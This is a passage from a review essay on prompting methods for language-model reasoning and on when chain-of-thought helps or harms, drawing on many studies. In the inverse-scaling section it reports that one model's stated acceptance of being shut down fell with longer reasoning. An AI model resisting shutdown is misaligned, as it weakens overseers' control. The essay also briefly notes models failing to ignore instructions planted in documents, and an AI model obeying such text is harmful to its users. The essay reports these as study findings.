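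In another case, the restatement added a false statement. An interior design firm charges 129 dollars to hang 4 mirrors, 1 chandelier and 10 pictures, and 15 dollars for each extra item. A customer has 6 mirrors, 2 chandeliers and 20 pictures, so she has 13 extra items and should pay 324 dollars. The restatement listed all 28 of her items as extra, which led to a bill of 549 dollars.

In both cases the model relied on its own restatement even though the original problem was still in the prompt, so keeping the original is only a partial safeguard. System 2 Attention is riskier in this respect because its second call does not include the original text.

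Abstraction causes a different kind of error because it deliberately leaves out detail. Among the Overarching Prompting failures that the researchers examined, a wrong abstract description or strategy caused about 18% of those on GSM8K and 14% of those on StrategyQA. Another 27% of the StrategyQA failures came from analysis that broadened the question too far. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes in reasoning or knowledge.

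Whether a rewrite is worth the risk depends on the input. If a problem contains no irrelevant text, the rewrite has nothing to remove but can still damage the problem, so I would skip it for short, clean problems. For a messy problem, I would first try telling the model to ignore irrelevant information, since that instruction can't delete anything. If a rewrite is still necessary, a user can reduce the risk by asking the model to copy the relevant sentences word for word and by keeping the original in the prompt.

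### Finding evidence in long documents

The facts in a short problem are all close together, but in a long document the model has to find the relevant ones before it can reason about them, and it may not identify them on a first reading.

In the HotpotQA question about the Jimmy Fallon ride, for example, the passage about the *Ghostbusters* show becomes clearly relevant only after the model finds that the ride replaced *Twister*, so a single filtering pass could discard it. When the facts form a chain like this, it is probably better to keep passages whose relevance is uncertain, or to alternate between searching and reasoning as Self-Ask does.

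Searching also brings in new distractions. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a calculator and a retriever, which fetches documents. The tools improved results on clean input, but when the input contained distracting text, the models did worse with tools than without them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied uncritically on whatever the tools returned, and that earlier mistakes led them to keep retrieving more irrelevant text.

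They also found that, on inputs with distractors, accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. Harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the drop in accuracy. Still, a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model has identified the relevant facts.

Dividing the document is an option only when each part makes sense by itself. A recursive language model can instead search the document with code and put only selected passages in a prompt.

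Prompting alone did little in Lee and colleagues' own tests of remedies. They gave Qwen3-4B text that resembled the question, and measured its average over the same eleven tests:

| Remedy | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers | 31.5 |
| The same, with a further reward for identifying helpful information | 33.4 |

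The last method trains the model to pick out the relevant context, as a context-identification prompt asks it to. It produced the best score, but most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra reward added about two points here.

Yang and colleagues likewise got large gains from training. They trained one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on clean problems and another on problems with many distractors. On new problems with distractors and no more steps than those in training, the version trained on clean problems got every step right 35.9% of the time, and the version trained with distractors did so 78.0% of the time. The two did equally well on clean problems. On problems with more steps than either had seen in training, however, both scored below 20%.

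### Restating what the answer must satisfy

A model can also lose track of conditions on its output, such as a word limit, a list of required terms or a request for a whole number. Users can prompt it to list these conditions before it writes and check its draft against the list afterwards. This applies the idea of picking out relevant facts to the instructions.

However, repeating a condition doesn't ensure that the model meets it. o1 often repeated conditions without being asked, but o1-preview still scored lower than GPT-4o on Collie.

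Stating conditions clearly in the first place has better evidence behind it. It helped ChatGPT more than revision did in the Self-Refine test with given words. A model that restates its instructions can only work with what they contain, so the conditions need to be complete before the user asks the model to repeat them.

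## Does it help to prescribe a whole procedure?

Dividing a problem, revising an answer and picking out facts are each one part of reasoning. A prompt can also prescribe the whole process, from reading the question to checking the answer, as prompts for systematic analysis usually do. Such prompts raised the scores of many models from 2023 and 2024, with the largest gains when the procedure suited one kind of task. Adding more structure often made little difference and sometimes made results worse.

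### Plan first, then solve

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, examined 100 GSM8K problems that a version of GPT-3 had tried to solve when prompted with "Let's think step by step". It got 46 wrong. It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, left out a step in 12, and made a calculation mistake in 7.

To keep the model from skipping steps, Plan-and-Solve Prompting replaces "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense.

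For the pencil problem, a good PS+ response would start by listing 6 boxes, 24 pencils per box, 18 pupils and 5 pencils per pupil. It would then set out a plan to find how many pencils the school bought, subtract those it gave away, and take away a third of the remainder. The model would do the arithmetic only after making this plan. All of this happens in one response, whereas least-to-most prompting makes a separate call for each subquestion.

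Average accuracy over six sets of arithmetic problems was 70.4% with "step by step", 72.9% with the short plan prompt, 76.7% with PS+ and 77.6% with worked examples. On the 100 sampled problems, PS+ reduced missing steps from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5. Misunderstandings stayed at 27, which makes sense because a model that misreads a problem will also plan for the wrong problem.

The gain from PS+ is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings on each benchmark and used the highest-scoring one in their main results for GSM8K and AQuA. On AQuA, three similar versions of the long prompt scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%.

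Another of their prompts told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, without mentioning a plan. It scored 50.5% on GSM8K, compared with 56.4% for "step by step" alone. An instruction that does no harm in a longer procedure can evidently lower accuracy when the rest of the procedure is missing.

### Recall a similar problem

Unlike a plan, an analogical prompt tells the model to recall how similar problems have been solved, which encourages the method reuse that Wu and colleagues saw in o1. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues prompt the model to recall three relevant but distinct problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the original. The model does all this in one response, and nobody has to write worked examples.

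In one example, an airline sets aside three steak and three fish meals for a crew of six, and the question is how likely it is that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first recalled problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back. It then used the same method on the meals and correctly answered 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 33.9% when prompted to think "step by step", 34.9% with five fixed worked examples and 37.3% with examples it recalled itself. The gain was larger on some other tasks, such as sorting words, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.2%. For programming problems, having the model write a short tutorial on the main concepts before recalling examples also helped. Without the tutorial, the model tended to recall problems that looked similar but needed a different method.

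The recalled examples were often irrelevant or incorrect. Yasunaga and colleagues checked 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The examples were relevant and correct for 35 of the right answers, but also for 28 of the wrong ones. In 8 of those 28 cases, the model went wrong by relying too heavily on one example. Recalling only one example worked less well than recalling three, probably for the same reason.

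Weak models gained little from the method because they had trouble producing useful examples. An early GPT-3 model solved 6% of GSM8K problems with a "step by step" prompt, 9% with examples it recalled and 11% with examples retrieved from the benchmark's training data. A later version solved 61% with recalled examples and 57% with retrieved ones.

### Solve a simpler version first

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow-Thinking*, start from a rough solution instead. Their concern is that a model faced with many constraints may attend to the details and lose sight of the task. The method uses three calls:

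1. **Fast thinking.** The model removes the constraints and solves the general task that remains. For example, "build a three-story villa in the countryside" becomes "build a villa".
2. **Slow thinking.** The prompt restores the constraints, and the model improves its solution to meet them.
3. **Output inspection.** The model checks the result against the original task and corrects it if necessary.

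With GPT-3.5, the method reached 88.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 81.7% for "step by step". When the task was to write a story containing 20 to 30 given words, the share of stories with every word rose from 3% to 12%, and the average share of missing words fell from 17.8% to 12.6%. Volunteers who ranked six stories without knowing which method had produced each one put this method's story first 47.5% of the time.

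Sun and colleagues also tested the steps separately, using Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The model scored 72.5% without the method, 63.5% with the fast step alone, 78.1% with the slow step alone and 87.4% with both. The fast step's low score is expected, since the model is answering a different question. Even so, the rough solution from that step made the slow step much more effective.

The value of the final inspection is less clear. Adding it gave 90.1% in this test, but the main results list 88.1% for what should be the same method, model and benchmark. The study also doesn't compare the method with a simple vote among three answers, so part of the overall gain may come from making three calls.

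### Let the model choose the steps

Each of these prompts applies one procedure to every task. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, have the model put together a procedure for each kind of task from a list of 39 "reasoning modules". These are short, general suggestions, such as "How can I break down this problem into smaller, more manageable parts?" or a reminder to question assumptions. Building the procedure takes three calls:

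1. **Select.** The model receives the list and a few sample questions without answers, and picks the modules that seem useful.
2. **Adapt.** It rewrites them for the task. "Break the problem into subproblems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
3. **Implement.** It turns the steps into a form in JSON, a data format that pairs each label with a value. The labels name the steps, and the values are blank.

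The model then answers each question in a single call by filling in the blanks.

One task was to identify the shape that a series of drawing commands produces. With chain-of-thought prompting and with Plan-and-Solve, the model concluded that the line didn't close and chose "kite". The Self-Discover form made it write down where each segment began and ended. It then found that the last point was also the first, counted seven points and correctly chose "heptagon".

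The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In T4D, the model must decide what to do based on what the characters in a story know and believe.

| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard | T4D | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2, chain of thought | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| PaLM 2, Plan-and-Solve | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| PaLM 2, Self-Discover | 67% | 69% | 50.5% |
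| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4, Plan-and-Solve | 73% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |

Plan-and-Solve helped GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it was no better than chain-of-thought prompting. Self-Discover gained very little on MATH, where a difference of two points is only four of the 200 questions. Bad plans rarely caused the failures on MATH. Zhou and colleagues found that 87.5% of PaLM 2's procedures were correct and that about three quarters of its failures came from calculation errors.

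The gain on T4D was far larger. T4D questions are very similar, so a procedure that works well for one works well for nearly all of them.

### A form to fill in, or free text?

Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, tested what format the procedure should take and how specific it should be. They had two large open models write a new plan for every question, either as a JSON form or in prose, and compared these plans with the original method, which uses one JSON form per task. They built their own version of T4D because the original is not public.

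| Model and plan | BIG-Bench Hard | T4D | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one form per task | 86.6% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one form per question | 85.1% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one prose plan per question | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| Mistral Large, one form per task | 82.0% | 96.6% | not tested |
| Mistral Large, one form per question | 83.1% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
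| Mistral Large, one prose plan per question | 85.6% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Prose plans beat forms in every comparison at the level of single questions, by 9 to 12 points on MATH. Gunasekara and Ratnayake suggest that prose is closer to the text the models learned from. Mathematical notation is also awkward to write in JSON, where backslashes and quotation marks have special meanings. And a form fixes the steps before the work begins, so the model has no obvious place to record a change of approach.

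On T4D, one form for the whole task did far better than a new plan for each question. The model wrote that form after seeing ten sample questions, which probably clarified what the task required. Showing the models five sample questions before they wrote each prose plan also raised Llama's score to 86.4% and Mistral's to 88.3%.

None of the tests included ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The study is therefore good evidence that prose plans are better than JSON forms for these models, but it doesn't show that either is better than letting the model reason as it normally would.

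### When the procedure doesn't suit the task

A fixed procedure makes the model reason at length about every question, including those where reasoning doesn't help. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) measured the effect by prompting 15 models to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, either immediately or after reasoning.

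On average, the slow prompt raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues explain that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and that the extra text may introduce errors.

Self-Discover, by contrast, helped PaLM 2 most on tasks that draw on world knowledge, such as recommending films. These tasks mostly require common facts, so the model probably knew them already and benefited from a procedure that led it to use them in its reasoning.

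The slow prompt also worked better for some models than others. With it, the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers but changed 32.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy over the whole test fell from 53.9% to 50.0%. Llama 70B changed only 7.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.4%.

### When the procedure displaces a better one

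A capable model may already have a good way of approaching a problem, and a template can replace it with a worse one. The most striking evidence comes from training rather than prompting. For *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five kinds of reasoning to go between the instruction and response in each of 21,000 pairs: a free monologue, a decomposition with fixed steps, a series of questions and answers, a debate, and a draft followed by criticism. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on each kind.

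The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which another model preferred the response over one from an early version of GPT-4.

| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
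| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and answers | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Draft and criticism | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from most kinds of structure, while the largest does better without it. The table supports this only loosely, because decomposition was the only structure that harmed the largest model, and the free monologue was also best for two of the three smaller ones. The monologue lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points, which fits no obvious pattern and suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs.

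Wen and colleagues attribute the harm from decomposition to its rigid steps. Short responses may be another cause. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the largest model trained on decomposition won 24.7% of comparisons, or 35.6% after correcting for length. The version trained without reasoning won 39.1%, or 40.8% after the correction. Correcting for length removes most of the gap, but about five points remain, so the structure itself probably did some harm.

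### Procedures taken from successful reasoning

Researchers can derive a procedure from reasoning that led to correct answers instead of inventing one. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* does this separately for each type of problem. The researchers labelled the elements of reasoning in each model's text, such as setting a goal or verifying a step, and recorded which element followed which. They then built a chain of up to seven elements, starting with the opening most closely associated with success and repeatedly adding the next element with the strongest such association.

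For a dilemma, the prompt tells the model to identify the competing positions, think of possible resolutions, and then work out what would follow from each.

This guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy by 18.8 points on dilemmas, about twice their average gain on ill-structured problems. Weaker models lost accuracy. The study also found that models most often start constructing a solution before they have understood the problem, while successful reasoning starts with identifying the relevant features and constraints. These results are some of the best evidence that systematic analysis helps, at least for strong models and open-ended problems.

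A dilemma has no single right answer, however, so GPT-4.1 judged "accuracy" on such problems by comparing each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gain could come from responses that were more like Claude's without being wiser.

The weaker models' losses fit the other prompting results. Early GPT-3 models had trouble recalling useful examples, and the smallest Qwen model did worse when it reasoned. Llama 2 70B wrote poor Self-Discover procedures, but following one written by GPT-4 raised its score on one task from 42% to 52%. So a weak model may be able to use a good procedure it couldn't have devised. The small models in Wen and colleagues' study differ because they had been trained on thousands of examples of each pattern.

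### Using a procedure only when needed

A system can also reserve the full procedure for questions that seem to need it. In *HDFlow*, Yao, Mi and Yu (2024) prompt a model to answer with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and then check each step. If the check fails, the model analyses the problem, divides it into subtasks, and designs a workflow that assigns each subtask to a specialised prompt or to code.

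With GPT-4 Turbo, using these workflows on every problem improved accuracy over chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 22.4% across four benchmarks. Starting with the quick answer used fewer tokens and gave the highest accuracy on three of the four. Much of the improvement could come from running code, since one benchmark was the Game of 24, which a short program can solve by trying every combination.

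The approach also depends on how well the model checks its own first answer. If the model misses a mistake, the system returns the wrong answer and never starts the longer procedure.

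## On which tasks does reasoning first help or harm?

Reasoning before answering helps most on tasks that require calculation or formal logic. It makes little difference on most questions about facts or common sense. It can lower accuracy when the task depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, on an exact format or on ignoring distracting text. Newer models don't always lose accuracy on these tasks.

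### Where the gains are

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) began by comparing published results for chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 with suitable experiments, which gave 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

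They don't count that last difference as a success, because reasoning uses more computation than a direct answer. Several of the larger gains outside the three categories were also on tasks that involve calculation, though less obviously. One spatial task, for example, mostly requires counting steps.

Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 benchmarks. Reasoning prompts raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but hardly changed scores on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Different reasoning prompts gave similar results, so the kind of task mattered much more than the prompt's wording.

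On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning first came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, so MMLU is not the exception it first seemed to be. The equals sign is only a rough marker of mathematics, since its presence depends partly on how the model answered. But the result agrees with Yang, Gao and Wu's scores by subject, where mathematics gained most.

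Sprague and colleagues argue that reasoning helps when carrying out the steps takes a lot of calculation or record-keeping. Tasks that need several steps don't always benefit. StrategyQA and MuSiQue both have questions that combine several facts, but reasoning significantly helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and brought no overall gain on MuSiQue.

Later results on reasoning models are similar. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports negligible benefits from reasoning when a model only has to recall facts, however hard the questions are. On simple reasoning problems, most of the benefit went to models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individuals would answer a survey. Turning on reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points but made Qwen 3 take 21 times as long per prediction.

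### Does reasoning help with the plan or the calculation?

To find out, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan as a short program. For the pencil problem, the plan could be:

- bought = 6 × 24
- given = 18 × 5
- left = (bought − given) × 2/3

The model then either gave the result immediately or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, an ordinary program ran the plan. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and the program was an automated theorem prover.

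Models usually had to work through the steps of a plan, not just have one, to get most of the gain over direct answers, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps with execution. The external program did better still in most comparisons, even though a plan it couldn't read counted as wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, as a random guess. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs.

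This limits the case for reasoning prompts even in mathematics, at least when a tool is available. Reasoning can also keep a model from using its tools. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), one model got a calculation wrong in its reasoning, although it ran the necessary code when reasoning was off. Another concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it. These examples don't show how often reasoning interferes with tool use.

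### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognise. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six psychology experiments of this kind to see whether reasoning would harm models too. It clearly did in three:

- **Artificial grammars.** Hidden rules determine which letters can follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules and judged whether a new string did.
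- **Faces.** The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the right group for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle.

The table shows how results changed from direct answers to chain-of-thought prompting for the three models given all three tests. Random guessing would score 50% on grammars and 20% on faces.

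| Model | Grammars | Faces | Rounds needed to learn the vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The paper's abstract highlights a loss of 36.3 points, which is the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly on a subset of the grammar problems. Because these are different models, GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points when it reasoned first is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning.

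Liu and colleagues suggest that some patterns are hard to put into words, and that reasoning pushes the model towards simple rules it can state. The vehicle task provides the best evidence. With reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number the simple rule sorts correctly. Given a strongly worded instruction to match licence plates, models learned as quickly with reasoning as without it. So reasoning did harm here by leading the models to the wrong strategy.

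The explanation is less certain for the other two tasks. In the face task, all five candidates matched the same description of features such as age, hair and eyes, so that description couldn't identify the right one. But reasoning also lowered accuracy in an easier version where the descriptions could differ. In the grammar task, neither Tree of Thoughts nor hints about a better way to reason brought accuracy close to that of direct answers. This is consistent with a pattern that is hard to put into words, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

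The human pattern did not carry over to the other three tasks:

- **Contradictions.** People become worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the same set.
- **Tilting glasses.** People judge the water level in a tilted glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models probably have no such sense of movement to lose, and reasoning made no significant difference.
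- **Choosing a flat.** People can choose badly when they deliberate over dozens of details that they saw only briefly. A model can reread the details, and reasoning mostly helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when one flat was clearly the best. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. It often gave no answer after reasoning, and its accuracy on one set of choices fell from 44% to 5%.

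Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 results with random samples of 50 from Sprague and colleagues' data. None of 100,000 samples had a larger average loss. This comparison overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and are not independent. Still, psychology seems a useful place to look for cases where reasoning does harm, as long as researchers then test each one on models.

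Related tests on other tasks give mixed results. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model predicted students' most common wrong answer with 40.2% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the ordinary version. But the reasoning version was 3.4 points better at judging which test questions best separate strong students from weak ones. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), reasoning lowered average accuracy from 58.2% to 55.4% when 12 models judged the symmetry of silhouettes, though this difference could be due to chance. Reasoning raised accuracy on some other visual tasks.

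*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, and attributes the loss to pattern recognition. This explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, because LogiQA2 consists of logic questions.

Relying less on learned patterns can also be an advantage. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that tests of implicit bias draw on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammars. On these tests, a model that relies less on its learned associations may give fairer answers.

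### Following instructions

Instructions about the form of an answer are often easy to understand but easy to break. For example, a single comma breaks the rule "use no commas". In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested such rules with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose rules a program can check, and ComplexBench, which combines rules that depend on one another.

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores on IFEval for all but one model, and on ComplexBench for every model. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 86.9% to 79.5%. Built-in reasoning lowered scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with its reasoning mode off and 90.2% with it on.

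Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the model neglecting simple rules while it plans the content, or adding something that seems helpful but is forbidden, such as a comment after a response that should contain only a quotation. They also measured how much attention the model paid to the words stating the rules as it wrote its answer, and found less after reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention is divided among all earlier tokens. A long chain of reasoning would therefore reduce the share for the rules even if the model still used them properly.

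They also trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason. It recovered much of the loss, but on IFEval, 10 of the 13 models in their main table scored higher with no reasoning at all.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. On IFEval, turning reasoning on lowered the prompt pass rates of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the rates of three of four Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. The net changes were small, but 10–20% of Qwen3's results switched between pass and fail.

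Reasoning helped with some kinds of rules and hurt with others. Qwen3 gained 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a word count, but lost 8.5 points on rules about exact form, such as using only lowercase letters. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing Qwen3's results, so the split in those models is weak evidence. But it also appeared in all four Hunyuan models, which gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on the first group and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on the second.

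Answer length explains much of the loss on exact form, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about two points. Forgetting the rules seems less likely to explain the failures on the counting and coordination rules. In the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a failure, the reasoning contained text that was more relevant to the rule than usual, so the model had apparently considered the rule but failed to apply it.

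The two studies disagree on some details. Li and colleagues list wrapping the answer in quotation marks among the things that reasoning improves, while Senthil Kumar found that it consistently got worse with reasoning.

Newer models follow harder instructions much better when they reason. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of 4 to 10 user messages that introduce up to three rules, and the last response must satisfy all of them. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model satisfied every rule.

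| Model | Least reasoning tested | Most reasoning tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% | 23.1% |

The rules include some that require counting, such as putting a keyword at an exact position or keeping the length within a range, so the gains fit Senthil Kumar's results. Across the 14 models tested, rules from the first message were followed as often as those from the last, which is evidence against forgetting in conversations of this length. With reasoning, however, Qwen3.5's responses grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

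Results are mixed when the text contains instructions the model should ignore, such as commands in a reference document. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring such instructions, but helped larger models with a different design. The effects of size and design are hard to separate in this study.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

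The previous comparisons mostly concern whether a model should reason at all. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a reasoning model reasons for longer. In the controlled tests, they requested a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural tests, the model answered each question five times with no length requested, and they compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

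The controlled tests are better evidence than the natural ones that length causes mistakes. In the natural tests, difficulty with a question may lead a model both to write more and to answer wrongly, so the extra length could be a result of that difficulty.

The simplest task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability or some computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the added text was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural tests. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable in the controlled tests, and with code its accuracy rose as it reasoned for longer.

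The models' written reasoning often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors in an attempt to use every piece of information in the prompt. Attention measurements support this account. In Lee and colleagues' tests with distracting text, models gave disproportionate attention to the distractors, especially when they answered wrongly. This is not proof, because the wrong answers and the attention to distractors could have a common cause.

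A question that resembles a familiar puzzle can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. One states that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to apply the solution to the birthday paradox. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance. Irrelevant text would normally make a question harder, so this improvement is good evidence that the resemblance caused the errors.

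In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples with grades largely fixed the problem. Users who have real examples may therefore benefit more from supplying them than from extra reasoning.

On logic puzzles with many clues, the longest attempts tended to be the least accurate. They contained more second-guessing, while the shortest attempts worked through the clues systematically. But the controlled tests gave mixed results, so confusion may have caused much of the extra length.

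Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM8K, or even on GSM-IC, which includes irrelevant sentences. They built their tasks to find failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does. They also tested whether models would say they accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's rose slightly. These are stated preferences, and Sonnet 4's answers often expressed doubt that its preference was real.

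Several 2026 studies find similar harm on other tasks:

- **Questions with no definite answer.** In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised that a question couldn't be settled 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. Accuracy on questions that did have an answer barely changed.
- **What other people think.** *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about people's beliefs and intentions. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens helped, which suggests that the length itself did some of the damage.
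- **Trick questions.** In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning helped models interpret what a speaker meant but sometimes talked them out of a correct first answer about simple physics.
- **Spelling.** *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at identifying palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks it already did nearly perfectly.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with some reasoning and falls with too much. Researchers disagree about why. One view is that each extra step adds a chance of error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues instead that a model's attention has limited capacity. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites earlier findings that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it, and sometimes abandon a right answer when they revise.

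### Effects by type of task

The table shows the usual effect of reasoning compared with a direct answer, or of longer reasoning where noted in the task type. Newer models sometimes reason even when prompted for a direct answer, which can hide both gains and losses from reasoning.

| Task type | Usual effect | Likely reason | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, formal logic and symbols | Large gain, though running code often does better | Written steps keep track of intermediate results | Strong, from many models and benchmarks |
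| Recalling facts | Little change | Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned | Fairly strong |
| Common sense | Little change on average, with gains and losses by question type | The steps rarely require calculation | Fairly strong for models from 2024, thinner for newer ones |
| Patterns that are hard to describe | Loss, sometimes large | The model looks for rules it can put into words | Moderate, with large losses in 2024 models and mixed results on related tasks since |
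| Rules with exceptions | Much slower learning | The model keeps to a simple rule that is only mostly right | Good for the cause, but from only three models from 2024 |
| Instructions that require counting or coordination | Gain, large on hard tasks | The model can plan the whole answer and check it | Fairly strong, including models from 2026 |
| Instructions about exact form | Small to moderate loss | Longer answers have more places for a slip | Moderate, from two families of models |
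| Easy questions with distracting puzzles or code, with longer reasoning | Loss for some models, none for others | Irrelevant text enters the reasoning | Moderate, mostly from models from 2025 |
| Questions with no definite answer | Loss | Reasoning may push the model to choose an answer | Weak, from one study |

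## Do these prompts still help models trained to reason?

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step may add little, because it already reasons without being asked. In the largest controlled comparison, which used multiple-choice questions, reasoning prompts raised the accuracy of ordinary models by about four points but made no measurable difference to reasoning models. There is less evidence on mathematics and programming, and it is less consistent. Many models also write out their working even when the prompt forbids it, which makes it hard to measure what they can do without reasoning.

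### Eight prompts on the same questions

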